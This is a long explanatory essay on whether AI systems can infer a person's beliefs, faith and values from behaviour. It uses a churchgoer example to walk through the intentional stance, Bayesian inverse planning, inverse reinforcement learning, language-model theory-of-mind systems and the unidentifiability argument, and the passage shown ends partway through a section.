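# Can AI systems model human belief, faith and commitment? What behaviour reveals, and what follows for persuasion and manipulation

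## What does it mean to model a person's beliefs, faith and commitments?

To model a person's beliefs is to describe what that person takes to be true and use the description to explain or predict what the person does. People do this to one another constantly, mostly without noticing. Software now does a version of this when it uses a record of what someone has said, bought, watched or visited to estimate what that person thinks or wants. Philosophers have long argued about what such an estimate describes, while psychologists and computer scientists have tried to work out how anyone arrives at one. Faith and commitment are harder to model because a person who has them may keep acting the same way after the evidence, or her own mood, has changed.

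A hypothetical woman, Joan, attends the same church every Sunday. Her phone sends its location to a system that logs when she arrives and leaves. After three years, the log holds about 150 visits. What can the system infer about her?

An AI system can use Joan's attendance record to predict whether she will be in church next Sunday. Even the crude rule "she went last week, so she will go this week" will nearly always be right, without referring to God, hymns or Joan's reasons. But the same 150 entries are consistent with several explanations of why she goes. She may believe every line of the creed, or she may have stopped believing years ago and go because she promised her late husband that she would, because the choir is short of altos, or because her mother can't drive. Picking the right explanation is attribution, which means ascribing to Joan the mental states she actually has.

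Three years of undisturbed Sunday attendance also don't show how Joan would respond to an attempt to change her mind or her habits, because that depends on why she goes. A well-argued pamphlet against the existence of God might shake her if she goes because she believes, but would do nothing if she goes to sing. Disbanding the choir would have roughly the opposite effect.

Each of these achievements is possible without the others. Suppose the church has an app that sends reminders at random times, and its operator notices that a message on Saturday evening raises attendance. The operator can exploit that without knowing why it works. Joan's daughter may know exactly what her mother believes and still have failed for twenty years to argue her out of it. But the three are related, in that correct attribution tends to improve predictions about situations that haven't come up yet, such as the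 Sunday after the choir disbands.

### Belief, credence, desire, value, faith, commitment

To believe something is to take it to be true, in a way that guides what one says and does. Someone who believes that the chemist shuts at five, for example, walks faster at ten to five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that most beliefs are mundane and that people can hold them without thinking about them, since an ordinary adult has a vast number of beliefs but only a few in mind at any moment. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), a short entry for cognitive scientists, lists the belief that God exists alongside the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Believing a creed therefore counts as belief in the same broad sense as believing that the chemist shuts at five.

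A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certain that the claim is false) and 1 (certain that it's true). The usual way to determine the number is with a bet. If Joan thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it's open and nothing otherwise, so her credence that it's open is 0.75.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against equating belief with high credence. Someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still treat the question as open. Yet she may flatly believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. In *Can AI Help Us to Understand Belief?*, Vestrucci, Lumbreras and Oviedo (2021) grant that one could express religious beliefs as probabilities, but suggest that the transcendent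 object of those beliefs may make doing so questionable.

A desire is an attitude of wanting something to be so. If Joan believes that the picnic will stay dry and it rains, she is mistaken, but she isn't mistaken if she only wanted it to stay dry. A value is steadier and more general than a desire. It is a view of what matters that a person applies across many choices. A man who values honesty returns the extra ten pounds a cashier gave him, even though he would have liked to keep it.

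Faith is reliance on a person or a claim that goes beyond the evidence and persists through some evidence to the contrary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* has a homely example: a friend has promised to collect you from the airport, and you wait for her instead of calling a taxi. Still waiting when she's twenty minutes late would show the persistence. (Philosophers disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* notes, even about whether faith is a state of mind or something one does.)

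Commitment means binding oneself to a person, a cause or a course of action, so that later reasons to leave count for less. A student two months into a degree finds the classes much harder than she expected but stays, though the same discovery a week before enrolling might have sent her elsewhere. The economist Amartya Sen used the word in another sense, which Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains with Sen's own example. A person is committed in this sense if she hears about torture and feels no worse off personally, but thinks it wrong and is ready to act against it. Her choices then no longer track her own welfare, which makes it hard to infer her welfare from her choices. Commitment in the first sense creates a similar difficulty, because today's choice may reflect a decision made years ago more than what the person wants now.

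Belief, faith and commitment often occur separately. Many people believe that their local food bank does good work but have no commitment to it and have never donated. People can also stay committed when their belief weakens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an engaged man, John, who learns that half of all marriages end in divorce. He should become less confident that his own will last, but he can still marry in good faith. The encyclopedia's starkest case is Mother Teresa, who wrote in her journals that her doubts were at times so serious that she did not believe God existed, yet she remained dedicated throughout. Philosophers still disagree about whether she had faith without belief or a belief under strain. Either way, an observer who saw only her daily routine would probably have misjudged her state of mind.

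People's actions can also differ from their beliefs for reasons that have nothing to do with religion. A father at a frozen lake believes the ice is thick enough to hold his children, but he forbids them to play on it because they could drown if he is wrong. He decides what to do as if the ice will break, which philosophers call acceptance. Anyone who inferred his belief from his behaviour without considering the stakes would wrongly conclude that he thought the ice was thin.

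### What kind of thing is a belief?

Whether a computer could work out Joan's beliefs from her behaviour depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept the representational view, in which a belief is something inside the head that helps to cause behaviour. For example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, stores the fact, and forgets about it. Several days later, a video about molluscs brings it back, and Kai tells their daughter. The stored representation is part of why Kai spoke. On this view, behaviour is evidence of a hidden cause, as a cough is evidence of an infection. A program could make a good guess about what Kai believes, and the guess could be wrong even if every prediction drawn from it came true. In principle, evidence about Kai's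 brain could show that it was wrong.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as if it were true, for example, to assent to it when asked, to rely on it in plans and to show surprise if it turns out false. In one thought experiment, an alien named Rudolfo arrives by spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves just as his neighbours do. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if he has no brain.

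No belief produces a particular behaviour on its own. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks the umbrella will work and would rather not get wet. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it. Many dispositionalists have responded by counting private reactions too, such as silent disapproval or a feeling of surprise, and by including other beliefs and desires in the description. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that a prominent version of this repair, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, fails. If it does succeed, a complete account of how Joan would act and feel in every relevant situation would settle what she believes, because there would be nothing further to find out. But no log available to a computer comes close to such an account, and none records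 her silent disapproval.

A third group starts from the practice of making sense of people. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation says it does. If that's right, a program that found the best interpretation of Joan's behaviour would have found her beliefs, without needing to look inside her head.

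Dennett attaches conditions that make this less good news for the program than it sounds. His method also works on a lectern. If we treat it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. The attribution is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do. A story about beliefs therefore has to fit and also yield predictions that one couldn't easily have made without it. "Joan believes in God, therefore she will be in church on Sunday" fails that test for anybody who has the log.

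In Dennett's opposite example, Martians know so much physics that they can perfectly predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, without ever attributing a desire to him. Dennett argues that they would still be missing something real, because countless other movements, or another person, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. A human eavesdropper who hears a woman say on the phone that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and should pick up some wine can predict that two people will arrive in the driveway with a bottle. The Martians would have to trace every car at every junction to make the same prediction.

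Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may do equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. He expects this where people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. But he thinks the chance of radically different interpretations having equal support is practically negligible for creatures as complicated as human beings, because fewer interpretations fit a system that has more connections to the world. A bare thermostat has so few connections that its "belief" might as well be about the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and a fuel budget, fewer interpretations would fit. Joan is as richly connected to the world as anyone, but her attendance log is much more like the thermostat, because it records only whether she was present, and nearly any interpretation of her would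 fit that record.

### What the data can settle

In computer science, a policy is the full rule for what a person does in each situation, including situations that have never arisen. Joan's log records only a small part of her policy, what she does on ordinary Sundays. Her policy also includes what she would do if she had flu, or on the Sunday after the vicar resigned in disgrace. A reward function is a numerical description of how much a person values each outcome or action, with positive numbers for the singing and for keeping a promise, and a negative number for the cold walk.

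A reward function or a belief is identifiable if only one candidate fits the available data. Joan's reason for going to church is not identifiable from her log, and another three years of similar entries would not help, but a different kind of Sunday might. If she still goes when the choir breaks for the summer, singing becomes a less likely explanation, although the creed and the promise to her husband still explain her attendance equally well.

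*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a mathematical framework, inspired by Dennett, for examining whether a system's whole policy would be enough to identify its beliefs and goal. In this framework, a theorist studies something like a robot that someone else designed for a purpose unknown to the theorist. The theorist knows how the robot would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, which is vastly more than anyone will ever know about Joan. The theorist may then ascribe to it any combination of beliefs and goal for which its behaviour would be the best possible. Every system has at least one such combination, though it may be as trivial as the lectern's, and in general many qualify, so even the whole policy is not enough to single one out.

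I̶t would be a mistake to conclude that Joan's mind is unknowable.

The framework allows every interpretation, even contrived ones, whereas Dennett accepts only those that ascribe beliefs and desires the agent ought to have. It also assumes that the agent has a single goal and pursues it ideally, which is true of few churchgoers. But the result suggests that even unlimited data on behaviour has to be combined with assumptions about what people tend to want and how well they reason.

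People supply such assumptions for one another through theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict or explain behaviour. In a simple example from *Awareness of Belief* (Butterfill, 2001), Molly believes that it's raining, and Tom is aware of her belief. Tom need not share it. If he has seen that the water is coming from a neighbour's sprinkler, he can predict that Molly will pick up an umbrella she doesn't need, and he knows to point out the sprinkler if he wants to change her mind.

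Persuasion changes a person's beliefs or choices by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or subverting their reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, though philosophers dispute exactly where it begins.

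## How does a computer infer beliefs and desires from behaviour?

In the sprinkler example, Tom reasoned forwards, from Molly's belief that it was raining to the umbrella she would pick up. A computer that watches people usually has to reason backwards, from the umbrella to the belief. One common method is Bayesian inverse planning. A programmer describes how someone with given beliefs and desires would choose what to do, and the computer uses that description to find the beliefs and desires that best explain what the person did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this method as an account of how people interpret one another's actions.

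The computer starts with a list of possible combinations of belief and desire. For each one, it calculates how probable the observed action would have been. Then it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies that probability by how plausible the combination was beforehand:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior probability, before the computer observes the action. The term on the left is the posterior probability, after the computer observes the action and rescales the results to add up to 1.

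### A man takes an umbrella

A man leaves home with an umbrella. Carrying it annoys him by 1 unit, and getting wet would annoy him by either 2 or 8 units. The probability he assigns to rain is either 0.2 or 0.8, so there are four possible combinations of belief and desire. The computer has no other information about him, so it gives each combination a prior probability of 0.25.

If he leaves the umbrella behind, he should expect to lose his credence in rain multiplied by the cost of getting wet. If he takes it, he loses 1 for certain. A perfectly consistent man would take it whenever the first number was bigger. Real people are less reliable than that, so let him take it with probability

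1 / (1 + exp(−(credence × cost of getting wet − 1)))

This is one half when the two options are equally good, and it climbs towards 1 as the case for the umbrella gets stronger.

| Credence in rain | Cost of getting wet | Probability that he takes the umbrella | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.38 |

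The computer's probability that he expects rain has risen only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.62, and so has its probability that he hates getting wet. It would have learned more if he had left the umbrella at home. Someone who expects rain and hates getting wet almost never does that, so the probability that both are true of him would have fallen to 0.003.

A doubter who hates rain and a believer who hardly minds it behave identically, because both expect to lose 1.6 by going without the umbrella (0.2 × 8 and 0.8 × 2). Observing a hundred more mornings like this one would not distinguish them. A heavier umbrella wouldn't help either, since the extra effort of carrying it would affect both men's choices equally. A morning when it's already pouring would help, because both men would then be certain of rain. The one who hardly minds it would still leave the umbrella behind about 27% of the time, and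 the one who hates it would do so less than once in a thousand mornings.

### Guessing what a hungry student wants

A single act doesn't break the tie, partly because the computer doesn't know what the man has seen. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, gave participants more information. They watched short animations in which a triangle stood for a student looking for lunch. The campus has two parking spots for three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), and either spot may be empty. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck when he leaves his office. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the Lebanese truck in the other spot. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

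On average, participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it never appears.

The researchers' model reaches the same conclusion. It works like the umbrella calculation, except that it also tracks what the student can see, updates his beliefs as he sees more, and treats each step as slightly undesirable to him. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense if he hopes for something better, and turning back suggests that the Lebanese truck wasn't what he hoped for. Because the observer knows when the student found out what was behind the building, the observer can use his route to distinguish what he believed from what he wanted.

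In the first experiment, 16 people rated 73 such scenarios for how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. The correlation between the model's answers and the average human rating was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw the route but not the food carts, and had to infer where three carts stood. The correlation was again 0.91.

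Baker and colleagues also tested simpler models. In one, the student always knew where every truck was. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.72 for desires but, unsurprisingly, about zero for beliefs, since it could not represent a mistaken belief. Another model used only the direction in which the student moved, with weights fitted to the participants' ratings. It matched the belief ratings (0.77) about as well as the full model did, but did worse on desires (0.62) and in the second experiment (0.61). In the first experiment, then, a model that did not represent mental states could predict people's judgements about the student's beliefs.

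All these correlations compare a model with human guesses, and a triangle has no real beliefs to check those guesses against. They show that the full model attributes mental states roughly as people do, not that it attributes them correctly. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally in situations where they don't. The researchers also left five scenarios out of the analysis because the student's route didn't fit the assumption that he was rational, and they tuned the randomness in his choices to match the participants' judgements.

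### Choices that lead to other choices

Inverse reinforcement learning applies similar reasoning to long sequences of choices, usually to estimate a reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and a program learns by trial and error to get more of it. The inverse method infers the reward from the behaviour. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s. They wanted to predict, for example, how Danish car buyers would respond to a much lower tax on new cars, even though the tax had hardly ever changed.

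The difficulty with sequences is that a choice may be good only because of what it makes possible later. A driver accepts a slow street now to reach a fast road in ten minutes. Bellman's equation deals with this by defining the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, a is an action, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. The sum Σ covers every situation s′ that might come next, each weighted by its probability p(s′ | s, a). The number β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best available action plus the discounted average value of the situations that action might lead to. The expression in square brackets is the total value of one particular action, written Q(s, a).

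Suppose a driver can turn left and spend 5 minutes getting to a junction 20 minutes from home, or turn right and spend 10 minutes getting to one 12 minutes from home. If only time matters and we ignore discounting, Q is −25 for left and −22 for right, so right is better even though its first stretch takes longer.

Real drivers sometimes turn left anyway. The softmax choice rule allows for this by making better actions more probable without making them certain:

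π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / σ)

The sum in the denominator covers all the available actions, and σ sets how erratic the choices are. With σ at 1, the driver turns right 95% of the time, and with σ at 3 only 73%. The umbrella formula is the same rule with two options and σ at 1. (The most widely used methods also replace the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoothed version, because a driver who is erratic now will be erratic at the next junction too.)

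Rawat and Rust describe two readings of that randomness. Economists usually assume that the driver chooses the best option but has reasons the observer can't see, such as a child in the back who needs the toilet. Much of the machine-learning work instead builds in a preference for varied behaviour, and one early version treated the variation as error. The formula can be the same in each case, so we can't tell from a good fit whether a left turn was a mistake.

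To fit the model, the researcher might describe the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features of a road, such as minutes, hills and tolls. The computer guesses the weights, solves Bellman's equation, and uses the softmax rule to find the probability of every turn that the drivers actually took. Multiplying those probabilities together gives the likelihood of the guess:

L(θ) = Π π_θ(a | s)

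where θ stands for the weights and Π for multiplication over all the recorded choices. The computer then adjusts the weights to raise the likelihood, and repeats. In a standard version of the method, the adjustment is easy to interpret. If real drivers climb fewer hills than the simulated ones, the penalty for hills goes up. Fitting stops when the two groups match. An early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that the researchers had held back for testing.

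This procedure estimates what the drivers want. Their beliefs are represented by p(s′ | s, a), and researchers commonly assume that people expect whatever really tends to happen, which economists call rational expectations. One can also assume what people want and estimate what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. With the reward fixed, the direction in which they serve is evidence of how they think each serve affects their chances. If both the reward and the beliefs are unknown, the umbrella problem returns, because in general more than one combination of the two will fit the same choices equally well.

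### Why Google Maps is an easy case

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) describes what Rawat and Rust call the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The team used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, reflecting how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved route quality by 16–24%. Much of the work went into making the calculation feasible, since the road network has hundreds of millions of states. Policies that allow for randomness were more robust than planners that look for a single best route, but they took much more computation. The team's solution has an adjustable planning horizon that trades robustness against computation.

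Route choice is an easy case, despite its size. A driver who turns into a street ends up in that street, so apart from traffic there is little uncertainty about where an action leads, and little room for drivers to have strange beliefs about it. The system also only has to recommend routes like the ones people already choose, not predict what they would do if the world changed. Rawat and Rust give these two reasons for the success of a study of taxis in Shanghai, and both seem to apply to Google Maps.

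Joan's churchgoing has neither advantage. We don't know what she thinks would happen if she stopped going, and we want to know what she would do if the choir disbanded. Even for drivers, predicting a route more accurately doesn't explain why they take it. A reward function with a large penalty for hills predicts the same detour whether a driver's engine is weak or she is afraid of ice.

### Adding a language model

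A programmer can write out every possible arrangement of three food trucks, but not every belief and desire that might matter in ordinary life. Recent systems use a language model for part of that task.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, built a system that answers questions about the people in a story. For example, if Ann walks past the fridge and opens a cupboard, the system might be asked where she thinks the milk is. A language model first turns the story into a timeline of situations, actions and remarks. It then proposes a small set of mental variables that might be enough to answer the question, perhaps only Ann's belief, and a few possible values for each, such as "in the fridge" and "in the cupboard". Next, it estimates the probabilities that a programmer would otherwise have to specify, including how likely Ann would be to open the cupboard if she thought the milk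 was in the fridge. The system combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds another variable, such as Ann's goal, or goes one step further back in the story, and recalculates.

AutoToM scored 80.93% overall on five sets of test questions, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, scored 63.39% when asked directly. The gap was widest, 75.5% against 44%, on questions about people searching for objects at home, which come with very long descriptions. Choosing the mental variables by hand for each test raised the overall score only slightly, to 82.68%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer language models may gain less from being used this way. Zhang and colleagues report that the system sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. It also stops searching once its confidence in an answer is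 high enough, even if the answer is wrong.

AutoToM needs several calls to a language model for each question, which is too slow for a robot that has to help someone lay a table. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, moved the slow reasoning into training. Their model sees what a person has done so far and writes down several hypotheses about the person's mental state, with a probability q for each. A separate planner or language model then estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each hypothesis. The training score is

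Σ q × [ log P(actions | hypothesis) + log P(hypothesis) ] − Σ q log q

The first sum rewards hypotheses that explain the actions and were plausible to begin with. The second part rewards the model for spreading probability across several hypotheses, so that it doesn't settle on one too early. For the four possible umbrella carriers, the score would be highest if the model assigned them probabilities of 0.13, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.38, the same as Bayes' rule gives. The model can learn this without being told what the man really believed. After training, it produces its hypotheses in one pass, without the separate calculation.

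MindZero training raised accuracy on questions about people's goals and beliefs to between 1.7 and 2.5 times that of the untrained models. The researchers also tested it on two helping tasks. In the first, a simulated person in a grid world wants to bring two coloured blocks together, and the helper has to work out which two. The person finished 24.5% faster with help from the best MindZero model. The same model without the training gave no speed-up, and neither did the much larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction. In the second task, simulated household chores, the best MindZero model gave a speed-up of 19.1%, compared with 2.3% for the same model untrained and 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash.

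When 12 people did the household chores, the speed-up was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a real one. The helping tasks mainly test whether a system can work out what someone is trying to do, such as how many plates they want on the table, which is useful but much simpler than working out why Joan goes to church.

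### What every method assumes in advance

Each of these methods needs a list of hypotheses, a rule linking mental states to actions, and prior probabilities. In some systems a language model supplies part of this, but the assumptions still come from outside the behaviour the system is meant to explain.

The umbrella calculation considers only four possible men. If the real man is carrying the umbrella because he promised to return it to a colleague, he matches none of them. The computer will still assign a probability of 0.62 to his expecting rain, because the four probabilities have to add up to 1. A language model can propose a longer and more sensible list, but any explanation it leaves out gets no probability. Considering several explanations also matters. When the MindZero team allowed only one hypothesis at a time, the speed-up on household chores fell from 19.1% to 10.3%.

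Changing the rule that links mind to action can change the conclusion even when the action stays the same. Suppose the man chooses much more consistently, with σ at 0.2 instead of 1. The probability that he neither expects rain nor minds it drops from 0.13 to 0.02, and the other three possibilities become almost equally likely. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has adapted inverse reinforcement learning to people who plan imperfectly, or tried to tell whether a poor choice comes from bad planning or from mistaken beliefs.

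Prior probabilities help rule out some implausible explanations. In the household tasks, a model rewarded only for explaining actions could guess that the person wanted every object in the house, which would make almost anything she picked up look likely. MindZero avoids this by having a language model judge whether each goal is plausible. Priors also matter when the behaviour fits two explanations equally well. Suppose the man with the umbrella lives in a dry town, and the computer's prior makes a credence of 0.2 in rain nine times as likely as one of 0.8. After he takes the umbrella, the probability that he is the doubter who hates rain is 0.55, and the probability that he is the believer who hardly minds it is 0.06. The ratio is still nine to one because he was equally likely to take the umbrella in either case.

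## Can behaviour alone show what a person values?

The umbrella calculation gave a definite answer because the programmer had assumed beforehand how the man turns his beliefs and wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a computer could infer about someone's values without such an assumption. They concluded that it could infer almost nothing, even given exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

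### Any values can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. One is her reward function R, with values between −1 and 1. The other is the planner p, which is whatever process turns R into a policy, so her habits, biases and lapses of memory all belong to p. If π is Joan's policy, a planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour when

p(R) = π

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Joan might love God, hate God or care only about stamps, and in each case some planner would have her attend church every Sunday.

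Nobody thinks that this planner is a realistic description of a person. But to rule it out, the computer needs some view about which planners are realistic, and Joan's behaviour can't supply one, because the planner reproduces all of it. Bayes' rule runs into the same gap. The probability of Joan's behaviour, given her values, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum covers every possible planner. Without P(p), a prior probability for each planner, the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

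The gap matters most when a system has to act on Joan's behalf. Regret is how much less value she gets, by her own reward function, than she could have had. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose a self-driving car must either take Joan to church or leave her at home, and she values one of these at 1 and the other at −1. If the car chooses wrongly, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1. The bound means no strategy has a better worst case than the coin toss. The car might still do well by Joan, but her behaviour alone can't guarantee that.

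### Three absurd accounts of Joan

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any policy whatsoever. In Joan's case, they look like this:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What a helper might do if it accepted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes by fixed habit and values nothing | Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| She values exactly what she does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing it, mistakes included |
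| She hates what she does and reliably does it | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her away from church |

People's actions don't always match what they value, because people make mistakes. Joan can lock herself out of the house in the rain without wanting to stand in it. If we assumed that she values exactly what she does, we could never count any of her actions as a mistake.

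The account in which Joan hates church reverses both what she wants and how she pursues it, and sensible explanations can be reversed in the same way. Her daughter might say that Joan loves singing and goes where the singing is. The reversed explanation is that Joan hates singing and is very good at getting what she hates. Both explanations predict that she attends the same services. In symbols, the reversed planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R).

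### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and one might hope that this preference would rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

Any explanation that fits Joan has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so the length of the policy sets a rough minimum. Each absurd account needs only a line or two more than that. This holds even if the shortest description of Joan's behaviour includes her real values, which it may, since "she loves singing" summarises what she does on many Sundays. The habit account's program can use the sensible account to work out what Joan does, then discard the values and label the result a habit, so it is never much longer than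 the sensible account.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to separate what people want from their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete description of their behaviour only has to include what each person would pay. An account of their values also has to include how much of each person's price was a mistake, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

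They call this last claim a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible account, which would more or less solve the original problem. Instead, they point to how much people disagree about such things. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people shown a well-known puzzle about gambles disagree about which choice is rational.

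The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Joan is the single character 0 and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones. In these, short programs can perform operations like putting a minus sign in front of a reward function, though how short they must be is a matter of judgement.

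I think the argument needs less than the conjecture.

A preference for simplicity would pick out the sensible account only if that account were much shorter than its rivals, and in any reasonable language it isn't. If the conjecture is false, simplicity merely gives no basis for choosing between them. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

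### Assuming that Joan is roughly rational

Joan's friends face the same problem as the computer, but none of them suspects that she goes to church because she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. A programmer can give a computer similar assumptions. One is the softmax rule, under which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

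That rule excludes all three absurd accounts, but the reward function is still only partially identifiable, meaning that the data rule out some candidates and leave a whole family of others. Rawat and Rust give a simple example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. If Joan goes to church on 90% of Sundays, going has a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.11, and staying at home has a reward of log 0.1, or about −2.30. With σ at 1, the softmax rule converts these rewards back into exactly 90%, so they fit her behaviour perfectly but only restate how often she attends.

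The model can fail when circumstances change. Suppose Joan finds the service dull and goes because her friends have lunch together afterwards. The logarithm counts all the value of the lunch as value of the service. If the lunches stop, Joan will stay at home, but the model will still predict that she goes 90% of the time.

The logarithm is one of infinitely many reward functions that fit equally well. If r is Joan's true reward function, so does

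r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

where h attaches any number you like to each situation. In effect, Joan receives a payment when she enters a situation and gives it back when she leaves. Over time the payments cancel, so they don't affect what she does, provided that her actions lead where they always have. Economists often narrow the family down by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every situation, such as zero for staying at home. Rawat and Rust warn that if this is wrong, the model can fit perfectly and still make wrong predictions about a changed world. Some predictions do come out the same for every reward function in the family, and for those it doesn't matter which one is true.

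### Watching her somewhere else

If the lunches stop and Joan stays at home, an observer learns something they couldn't have learned from years of ordinary Sundays. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied how much an observer can learn from such changes when they choose the environments themselves, as a psychologist might redesign a maze for a mouse.

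Behaviour can leave a person's values ambiguous in two ways. Experimental ambiguity arises when an environment doesn't give the person a chance to reveal a preference. If the observer can freely change where each action leads, a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments removes it completely. Representational ambiguity arises because different sets of rewards can lead to the same choices in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices mean the same in dollars or cents. This ambiguity never goes away, but it is mostly harmless. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough to identify rewards up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

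Amin and Singh assume that the person acts optimally in every environment. Even then, they can't rule out that she values everything equally and just happens to behave as she does, so they set that case aside. Without the assumption of optimality, observing a person in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because Joan's policy already covers every environment, including the one without lunch. The habit account just includes more habits, such as staying at home when there's no lunch.

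Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only an unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is playing as if he has them. She calls his bet, perhaps because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps because she is attracted to Bob, believes he has the winning cards and wants him to win. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would need to know what each part of the program represents, and for a human Alice we would first have to work out what the parts of her brain represent.

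### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that what people value can be easier to infer from their behaviour when they are irrational than when they are rational, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they make.

Imagine that one man is slightly better off taking an umbrella (by 1 unit) and another is much better off (by 5). If both were perfectly rational, they would take it every time, and nobody could tell from their choices who benefits more. If both follow the softmax rule with σ at 1, the first takes it 73% of the time and the second more than 99%, so how often each man leaves it behind shows how much he values having it.

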